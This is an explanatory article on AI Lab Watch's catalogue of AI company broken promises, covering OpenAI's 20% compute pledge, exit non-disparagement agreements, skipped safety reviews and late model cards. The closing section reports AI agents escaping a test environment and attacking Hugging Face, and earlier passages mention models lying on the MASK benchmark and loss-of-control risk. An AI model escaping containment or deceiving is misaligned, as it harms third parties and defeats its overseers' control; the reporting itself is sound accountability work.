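# AI Lab Watch's catalogue of AI company integrity incidents and broken promises

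## What is the catalogue, and how does it decide what to list?

AI Lab Watch is a website where Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI governance, records what frontier AI companies do about extreme risks, such as developers losing control of a system or somebody using one to make a biological weapon. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models of their time. One page of the site lists "integrity incidents", cases in which a company broke a commitment, misled the public or behaved in a similarly untrustworthy way. A commitment here means a company's public statement that it will or will not do something that outsiders could later check.

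Stein-Perlman launched the site in beta in spring 2024. He had no funding or affiliation and worked alone, apart from advice from friends and help from a web developer. The site centred on a scorecard. He listed actions that he thought companies should take in areas such as risk assessment, security, internal governance and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend), and gave each company a percentage. He also added reference pages that do not affect the scores. He had wanted the project to get public attention, but some weeks before the launch he concluded that it was not on track to do so, and he published largely to find out whether the work was worth continuing.

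Some of the early criticism of the scorecard is directly relevant to the integrity page. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected that the scorecard gave companies points for voluntary pledges, which they can easily break. Another reader wanted it to credit companies with a record of making and keeping non-trivial commitments. A scorecard that rewards promises needs some check on whether companies keep them, and a list of broken promises provides part of that check.

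Stein-Perlman announced the list in July 2024 in AI Lab Watch's *New page*, a post of a few lines that also asked readers for suggestions. He arranged the list by company. Google DeepMind had a short section, and Anthropic's included a part on non-disparagement agreements, contracts in which a person promises not to criticise a company. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents than companies that say less in public, and that he knew of none at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, outside Musk's personal affairs. He praised DeepMind for mostly avoiding "being caught lying or breaking promises or being shady", which shows his rough test for inclusion. As "caught" implies, such a list can include an incident only after a leak, a resignation, a journalist's inquiry or a visible gap between a company's words and its acts.

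Broken promises, misleading statements and reversed policies call for different evidence. Showing that a promise was broken requires its original wording and a later act, or failure to act, that conflicts with it. A misleading statement is harder to establish because it can be literally true. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an example from The New Yorker, reported long after the list took shape. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, insisted at an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in" on a vast chip-making venture. Jan Leike, who then co-led one of those teams, wrote to urge him not to falsely suggest that the effort had approval. Altman may well have told the teams about the venture, but Leike was objecting to what listeners would infer.

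A company that openly reverses a policy may not have lied to anyone, but the people who acted on the old policy can still have a grievance. According to the same reporting, Altman assured the first people he hired that OpenAI would stay wholly nonprofit, and programmers accepted much lower pay to join. OpenAI later set up a profit-making company under the nonprofit, and in October 2025 it recapitalised as a for-profit entity in which the nonprofit holds 26%. Whether that was a breach of faith depends on how firm the assurance was and how much had changed in between, and reasonable people will differ on both.

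Difficulties like these help explain why the page has no ranking. Stein-Perlman had planned to add a higher-level comparison of the companies but gave up. He wrote on AI Lab Watch that he had little confidence in his overall judgments, and even less in those he could justify in a way others could check. He also thought the page was impossible to summarise well and warned readers against reading too much into the length of a section.

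### The commitments page

Stein-Perlman keeps a separate page of companies' commitments, which readers need in order to judge whether a company has broken one. In the AI Lab Watch post announcing the page, he called it the best of his reference pages. He argued that a company that has identified a good action should announce it as well as take it, because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through and may lead others to copy it. He wanted companies to distinguish binding commitments from explanations of their plans. Commitments can also be conditional. A company unsure how dangerous its models will become can promise a response to particular warning signs, and a company that would lose out by acting alone can promise to act once it is assured that its rivals will too.

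He also listed promises that no company had made at the time. No company had promised to stop deploying a model shown to have tried to escape, said anything concrete about using external auditors, or ruled out non-disparagement agreements. These gaps limit what a list of broken promises can contain.

Outsiders judge these companies in large part by two sets of joint pledges. One is the White House commitments, voluntary promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the US government in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits.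 Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the best models of mid-2023, so a company could release a weaker model without the tests and not break its commitments.

The Seoul commitments were made in May 2024, at an AI summit hosted by South Korea and Britain. The sixteen initial signatories included most of the White House group, along with xAI, the French company Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it had set itself. Outsiders can easily check whether a company met the deadline, but the Seoul text gives no standard for deciding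 when a framework is poor enough to break the promise. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and the finished version in late summer. Stein-Perlman called the finished version "dreadful" in the title of a newsletter issue, which is still listed in Reletter's directory entry, *AI Lab Watch*.

### Judging one promise: OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI made the most quoted safety promise of the period in July 2023, and its exact wording matters. The company announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Leike. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work, to be used over the following four years. Compute is computing power, in practice the use of large numbers of specialised chips, and it is the scarcest resource in AI research.

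In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it then held, to be used at some point in the following four years. Many people took this to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power overall. When Stein-Perlman launched his site, one reader complained that the scorecard ignored this "huge" commitment, which the reader equated with about 20% of the company's budget. Stein-Perlman replied that it was not huge. He said AI companies' use of compute was growing exponentially, so the pledged amount might be quite small by 2027, and the minimum consistent with the wording was already small.

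In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported the same vagueness inside the company. One of his sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The table below shows what each reading would mean if OpenAI's total compute had doubled each year from its July 2023 level, an assumption made only for illustration.

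| Reading of the pledge | Team's share of all OpenAI compute, year one | Team's share, year four |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 compute in every year | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the July 2023 compute in every year | 5% | about 0.6% |
| 1% or 2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1% to 2% | about 2% |

On any of these readings, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still have been giving the team at most a few per cent of its compute by the end. But the readings differ widely for the first year, which is the only year with much evidence.

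Kahn published that evidence in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

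Kahn's sources disagreed about when the problems with access began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman, who soon returned. That left the team without the one member who had enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said that the problem had existed from the start. The timing affects whether the case is a promise that the company meant to keep but broke because of a boardroom fight, or an announcement that was misleading when it was made because the company was never going to deliver.

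All of Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some fearing for their jobs and others for their equity under OpenAI's exit agreements. In the discussion of Stein-Perlman's site, however, one participant reported hearing OpenAI employees outside the Superalignment team complain that it had too much compute. This is hearsay, but both accounts could be true, because a team of 25 can have more chips per person than their colleagues and still have far less than a fifth of the total.

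In April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it soon afterwards on the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, the article is based on confidential memos, internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The documents include about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel papers that Sutskever compiled for the board. Memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, are a second important source, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever and Amodei both went on to run competing companies. Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither collection contains a smoking gun, and that the documents recount an accumulation of alleged deceptions.

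Farrow and Marantz relied on interviews for the compute pledge. In the passage that thezvi quotes, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. Leike, speaking by name, called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". Farrow and Marantz reported that when he complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

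OpenAI has answered only parts of this. It did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a public post and wrote of "harmony of safety and capabilities", but Kahn quotes nothing from it about the 20%. In a response to The New Yorker, OpenAI disputed the belief that it had reserved better hardware for profit-making work, which is a narrower point than the 1% to 2%. After the article appeared, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that the company's alignment team still existed and was among its largest and "most compute rich" research programmes, but gave no figure.

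The reported 1% to 2% is well short of the first two readings of OpenAI's promise in the table but exactly matches the third, so the number alone does not show whether OpenAI broke the promise. The third reading requires most of the compute to arrive in a fourth year, however, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. OpenAI could still argue that it pledged the compute to an effort rather than to that team, that its later alignment work counts towards the pledge, and that the four years do not end until July 2027. It could support that argument by publishing the figures. Without them, the evidence better supports the conclusion that OpenAI broke the promise as almost everyone, including its own researchers, had understood it. If Farrow and Marantz reported Murati's remark accurately, the announcement was also misleading.

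Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The last newsletter issue that Reletter lists, a survey of AI companies' policy advocacy, came out that month. His list therefore excludes companies' later conduct and later evidence about their earlier conduct, including the 2026 reporting.

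## What did the exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic require of departing staff?

Some of the people who described the Superalignment team's shortage of compute stayed anonymous because OpenAI's exit agreements put their equity at risk. Few outsiders knew what those agreements contained until 17 May 2024, when Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Piper (2024) reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares or similar units they had already earned. Five days later Vox published the documents, which former employees had supplied.

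OpenAI's termination letter gave departing staff who held vested units 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units. A release of claims is usually a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong non-disparagement duty, the secrecy clause and a broad ban on interfering with the company's business. In return, those who signed received only the right to keep units they had already earned.

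In practice OpenAI often allowed much less time than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the release expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study it, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature by the original deadline. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "doing things by the book".

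The company's power to do this came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles employees' equity. These documents repeated the 60-day rule and let the company reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it had dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion". They also let it decide who could take part in sales of units. Another clause, quoted in Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), allowed it to buy a holder out for cash at "Fair Market Value".

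### Why the threat worked

OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no such case has come to light. The threat still worked, largely because of how technology companies pay people. In the podcast interview *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*, McKenzie said that employees usually earn no equity for the first year, then receive a quarter of the promised amount at once and the rest month by month over three more years. People in the industry regard vested equity as close to salary already in their bank account. Piper told him that companies quite often offer severance pay in exchange for silence, and that many well-paid AI researchers would have turned down such an offer but felt differently about losing millions of dollars they had already earned.

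OpenAI could also make the units nearly worthless to their owner without cancelling them. Employees of a private company cannot sell their units freely. They have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy from staff. One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers that no longer mentioned cancellation but warned that he would be excluded from future tender offers. Had OpenAI done so, he would have kept units he could not sell, and the company could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

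The secrecy clause protected the arrangement because people who had signed could not warn colleagues who were about to leave. Piper had heard rumours of the non-disparagement terms for years before she learned about the equity threat. The story came out partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing and said publicly that he had given up a large sum to do so. Other departing staff helped by keeping written records. Piper told McKenzie that when OpenAI suggested a phone call, some insisted on email so that they had a record of what the company had asked of them.

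### What Altman knew

An OpenAI spokesperson first told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company said they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May, Altman wrote that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that the company had never used it, and that it should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

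Several executives had signed the papers that Vox then published. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, had signed the letter with the 60-day threat. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the last page of the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, three times. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

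Altman's signatures prove that he formally approved the power to cancel vested equity thirteen months before he said he had not known about it, but not that he read the clauses. Chief executives sign many documents drafted by lawyers, and "this" in his apology could refer to the pressure on departing staff rather than to the text. The incorporation documents do not show that he knew about the seven-day deadlines or the emails. But the clauses were unusual for the industry and governed a large part of his staff's compensation, so not knowing about them would itself be a serious failure. The circumstantial argument against him is that, if he knew departing staff routinely promised lifelong silence, he had reason to wonder what they received in return.

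Kwon's signature is harder to explain away, since his letter stated the threat in one plain sentence. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that the delay was his fault. Yet Lightcap signed exit papers with the same kind of terms on 29 April 2024, around the time the team caught the problem or later. OpenAI did not announce that it would change the papers until after Piper's article appeared. The evidence is enough to conclude that senior executives either ran the system knowingly or signed its key documents without paying attention, but it doesn't settle which was true of Altman.

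### The release

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). As worded, this covered Kokotajlo too. OpenAI also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms and to remove them from its standard exit papers.

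OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement duty unless it was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Mutual terms are more likely in agreements that people negotiated for themselves, and those people tend to be senior. Bloomberg therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees.

Outsiders could not easily tell how many former staff OpenAI had released, because anyone still bound by the secrecy clause could not say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed former staff and estimated that over 500 people might have signed. Several people on the list now had jobs that involved judging AI companies, including the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Only five people had publicly reported their release by the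 end of May, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI had left others out, since people with no complaint have little reason to announce a release. One person who had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees replied that they knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, apart from those with mutual agreements.

The message also didn't cover tender offers, so OpenAI could still punish critics by refusing to let them sell. It gave up much of that power in June. In a document that Newsio quoted, OpenAI promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value and to stop excluding former employees who worked for competitors. The second promise is hard to reconcile with a spokesperson's statement to Vox in May that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work".

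Current staff kept priority if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy. The rule mattered that December, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of units from about 400 current and former employees who together held $2 billion of eligible stock. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* that eligible current staff could each sell $10 million. Former staff could count on only $2 million, with more if demand allowed. This lower limit was a real disadvantage, but it applied to every former employee, whatever they had said about the company.

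### Anthropic's agreements

A few weeks after OpenAI's agreements came under scrutiny, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to agree never to criticise the company or reveal the agreement. He knew of no threat to vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the forum, and another co-founder, Jack Clark, confirmed that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had by default included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. People who had signed could now say so,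 he wrote, and the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns. He also regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could disclose them.

Habryka objected strongly to the word "unclear", because the agreements he knew of explicitly forbade disclosure. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, then published his own terms in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. His confidentiality clause unambiguously covers "the terms and existence of this agreement". Some participants in the discussion suggested that McCandlish may not have known the wording. Anthropic then said it was not claiming that it had never offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and repeated that everyone was now free to talk about having signed one.

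Nanda's other terms were milder than OpenAI's. The duty was mutual, with exceptions for whistleblowing protected by British employment law and for reporting crimes to the police or breaches to regulators. He received a cash payment and had no equity to lose. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him, though he did not contest the secret non-disparagement terms. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. After Habryka's post he asked to be released, and Anthropic freed him from both clauses.

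A startup founder in the same discussion said severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. This makes it more likely that Anthropic had adopted standard wording without much thought. That excuse is weaker for a company that asks the public to trust it because its staff can hold it to account. It is also unclear how many people signed these agreements. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss, and one employee who left in 2023 said Anthropic had never offered him one.

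Both OpenAI and Anthropic had people sign agreements whose existence they could not mention. The companies differed most in the money at stake. Someone leaving Anthropic who refused to sign gave up a payment on offer, while someone leaving OpenAI risked losing pay for years of finished work. Refusing was therefore a realistic choice at Anthropic but not at OpenAI.

OpenAI corrected its agreements faster than Anthropic and in one respect went further. It wrote to former staff within a week of Piper's article and released most of them outright, though by then it had used the threat for about five years. Anthropic began changing its agreements two weeks after the OpenAI story broke, before anyone had publicly accused it, but said nothing publicly until Habryka did. It lifted the secrecy requirement for everyone but waived the non-disparagement duty only for safety concerns, so people who wanted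 a full release had to ask for one. Both companies kept mutual agreements in force by default, so OpenAI's general release would not have covered an agreement like Nanda's.

Neither company had broken a specific promise, because neither had ruled out agreements of this kind. OpenAI's case belongs in Stein-Perlman's catalogue because of the threats and the misleading denials. Anthropic's belongs there mainly because of the secrecy and McCandlish's use of the word "unclear". A reader of AI Lab Watch suggested adding Nanda's account to the Anthropic entry.

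### Staff's freedom to speak since 2024

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former OpenAI staff publicly accused the company of using hardball tactics to stop workers from voicing concerns, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower rewards created by Congress. These allegations were more serious than the claim that OpenAI banned criticism, because federal law protects reports of securities violations to the SEC.

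OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July that it had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. Its May release had excepted mutual agreements, and it is not clear whether OpenAI meant "all" to include them. OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous "Integrity Line" for raising concerns, opened in March 2024, and to a staff handbook that allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan were not satisfied. They wrote to Altman to ask how many reports the line had received, whether anyone had suffered for making one, and which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with a signed agreement (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The last question matters because a company can rewrite its handbook at any time.

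Legislators have since made some of this compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act include whistleblower protections for staff at AI companies. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic and then OpenAI have strengthened their whistleblower policies. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group, campaigned for AI companies to publish their policies, one of the companies sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

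Whistleblower protections mostly help people who report danger or lawbreaking to someone with the power to act on it. They may not protect a former employee who wants to tell the public that a company has become careless or that its chief executive can't be trusted. Nanda's agreement already had whistleblowing exceptions in 2022, but it still barred him from disparaging Anthropic.

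## Which models were released before the promised safety review or report?

AI companies have promised to check their models for dangers before releasing them and to publish what they find. The companies and their critics mostly argue about whether a promise covered a particular release, though breaches of these promises should be easier to prove than most because releases and reports have dates.

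### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up an early formal review of this kind, the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described it in a submission to the British government for that year's AI Safety Summit. The board had to review any model that reached a capability threshold the two companies had agreed on before the model's first release or "downstream deployment". The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies established the process in 2021, well before any law or outside pledge called for it.

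In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The board had not approved the test. The users did not know they were trying an unreleased model, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises the New Yorker investigation.

Outsiders noticed part of this within months. In early 2023, Microsoft released its Bing chatbot more widely, and it behaved so strangely in long conversations that the company limited them to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* then reported that public tests the previous November had similar problems. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That may well be true, but it doesn't identify the model Indian users were talking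 to two years later.

According to The New Yorker, OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by chance, when an employee asked board member Tasha McCauley whether she knew about it. Altman had briefed the directors at length without mentioning it. The public learned of it in June 2024, when Kokotajlo described the test to The New York Times. Microsoft denied his account and said the Indian tests had not used OpenAI's models. It later confirmed that he was right, though secondary reports disagree about when.

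The accounts also disagree about what OpenAI's leaders knew. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. In other accounts, OpenAI found out only afterwards. If OpenAI did object beforehand, Altman's silence towards the directors is hard to excuse, because he would have failed to tell them about a dispute with OpenAI's largest investor over a safety rule.

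Microsoft told the Times that it had not used the model at all, which was false. The spokesperson may have been passing on bad information from colleagues, but that would mean the company still had no reliable internal record of a skipped review more than a year later. Microsoft could have argued instead that a limited trial in one country was not a release. That argument would have been weak, because the review also covered downstream deployment, which seems clearly to include putting a model into a public search engine.

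### Late and missing model cards

The Deployment Safety Board worked in private, but companies report safety tests to the public mainly in model cards, also called system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits. Google and OpenAI signed the White House commitments, in which companies promised, without a deadline, to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

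| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | None, though xAI said it had tested the model internally |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | No new report at release | It ran on a model that Google had already evaluated |

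Google said it would publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model became generally available, and it did so about two months earlier. But the White House clause refers to public releases, and the public was using the "experimental" version within days. Google therefore kept its promise as worded, but people used its best model for about three weeks without any published account of its dangers.

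OpenAI's reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a report fits the pledge less well. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning that it had stronger models by 2025. But the White House commitments set the threshold in mid-2023, and GPT-4.1 passed it because it was clearly better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI could still argue that the release was not "significant", or that a report would have added little, since it released the more capable o3 with a full system card two days later. The missing report was probably a breach, though one that put few people at risk.

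xAI had signed only the Seoul commitments, which required some openness about how a company applied its safety framework but no card for each model. Fortune (2025) therefore measured Grok 4 against industry practice, and reported that xAI appeared to have skipped a report altogether where rivals had only been late. xAI published one about six weeks after the release. Musk has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, which makes the omission look bad, but it is hard to call it a broken promise.

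In its safety framework, Google commits to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning before it answers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, Gallagher points out that the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also done additional safety evaluations.

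A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google's first answer was false, and the public had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The inference is reasonable but unproven, because some of the jump in the score could have come from letting the old model reason for longer. Google could settle the question by saying which model it used.

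### The Seoul deadline

Several of the largest Seoul signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published their safety frameworks well before the February 2025 deadline. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not published one when the Paris summit opened. They have attracted far less criticism than xAI, even though xAI had produced a draft.

That draft was eight pages long, and Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. xAI gave itself three months to finish it, and *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that May that the company had missed that deadline too. The draft applied only to unspecified future models that xAI was not yet developing, so publishing it in February arguably didn't meet the Seoul deadline. On that view, xAI was six months late when it published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025.

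The finished framework did contain a rule that outsiders could check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 one week later with a score of 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that a model that writes and runs code on its own may pose a greater loss-of-control risk than a chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

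Stein-Perlman also objected to the rule itself, arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger that a capable system will pursue aims its developers did not intend and do great harm. A model could pass by being honest in ordinary conversation and still be dangerous, so he would find a score of 49% little more reassuring than 72%. He also did not believe xAI's claim, for which it had offered no evidence, that its security could already stop motivated criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing its most important model information.

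The threshold also seems very lenient, since it allows xAI to release a model that lies in 49% of test cases. But xAI exposed itself to criticism by choosing a number. If it had promised to deploy only models with "acceptable" honesty, nobody could have shown that Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rule. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 and that their effectiveness remained uncertain.

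### From pledge to law

California's SB 53 turned several of these pledges into legal duties. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing how it assessed catastrophic risks. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A report published three weeks late, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law if the model is large enough to be covered.

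SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, its first new model since going public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast wrote that the company had released it with no model card or safety benchmarks. The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken SB 53 by publishing no transparency report with the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Grok 4.5 does have a model card, so either it came out after the launch or the critics overlooked it. SpaceXAI writes that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities so that users know where it is most useful. SB 53 would also require a large developer to include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, whenever it published the card.

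OpenAI has faced more serious allegations that it did not follow its own framework. The dispute began in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required safeguards against misalignment for a model with this rating, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the watchdog had misread the policy, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". The company said the safeguards were required only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy.

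Gallagher notes two weaknesses in that defence. It relied on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI has said it has no robust way to evaluate. And two outside readers, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous. However, OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report published with the model, so it was not hiding the issue. No independent body exists to rule on such a dispute before a release.

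In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four kinds of danger: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories, giving it a risk tier from one to three in each, and applying matching mitigations. The Midas Project, a watchdog, checked the releases that followed. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 during the year.

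OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", which a company trying to conceal danger is unlikely to do. On cyber risk, the public arguably lost little from the missing tier.

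According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. Astra's system card therefore shows how OpenAI rated the model as a hacking tool, but not how it rated the chance of the model escaping human control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally. The newer framework uses the language of the European Union's code of practice, which has companies send detailed model reports to a regulator, so the tiers may be in documents that the public can't see. That would answer the charge that OpenAI ignored its framework, but OpenAI would still have to show that its public reports contained the summary that SB 53 requires. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it broke a commitment it had made only weeks before the first of the three releases.

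Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that the law only makes companies follow their own rules, and that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for the law, which Gallagher calls significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding mitigations attached to its risk tiers. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees an advantage in letting companies decide the content, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. He may be right, but this does not help outsiders find out whether a company has met the standard it chose. Most of the SB 53 allegations so far come from one small nonprofit that reads system cards.

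### California's case against OpenAI

California has since taken OpenAI to court, but mainly over a different failure. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the incident fell outside that law, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to pass a narrower law than the one he first proposed. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

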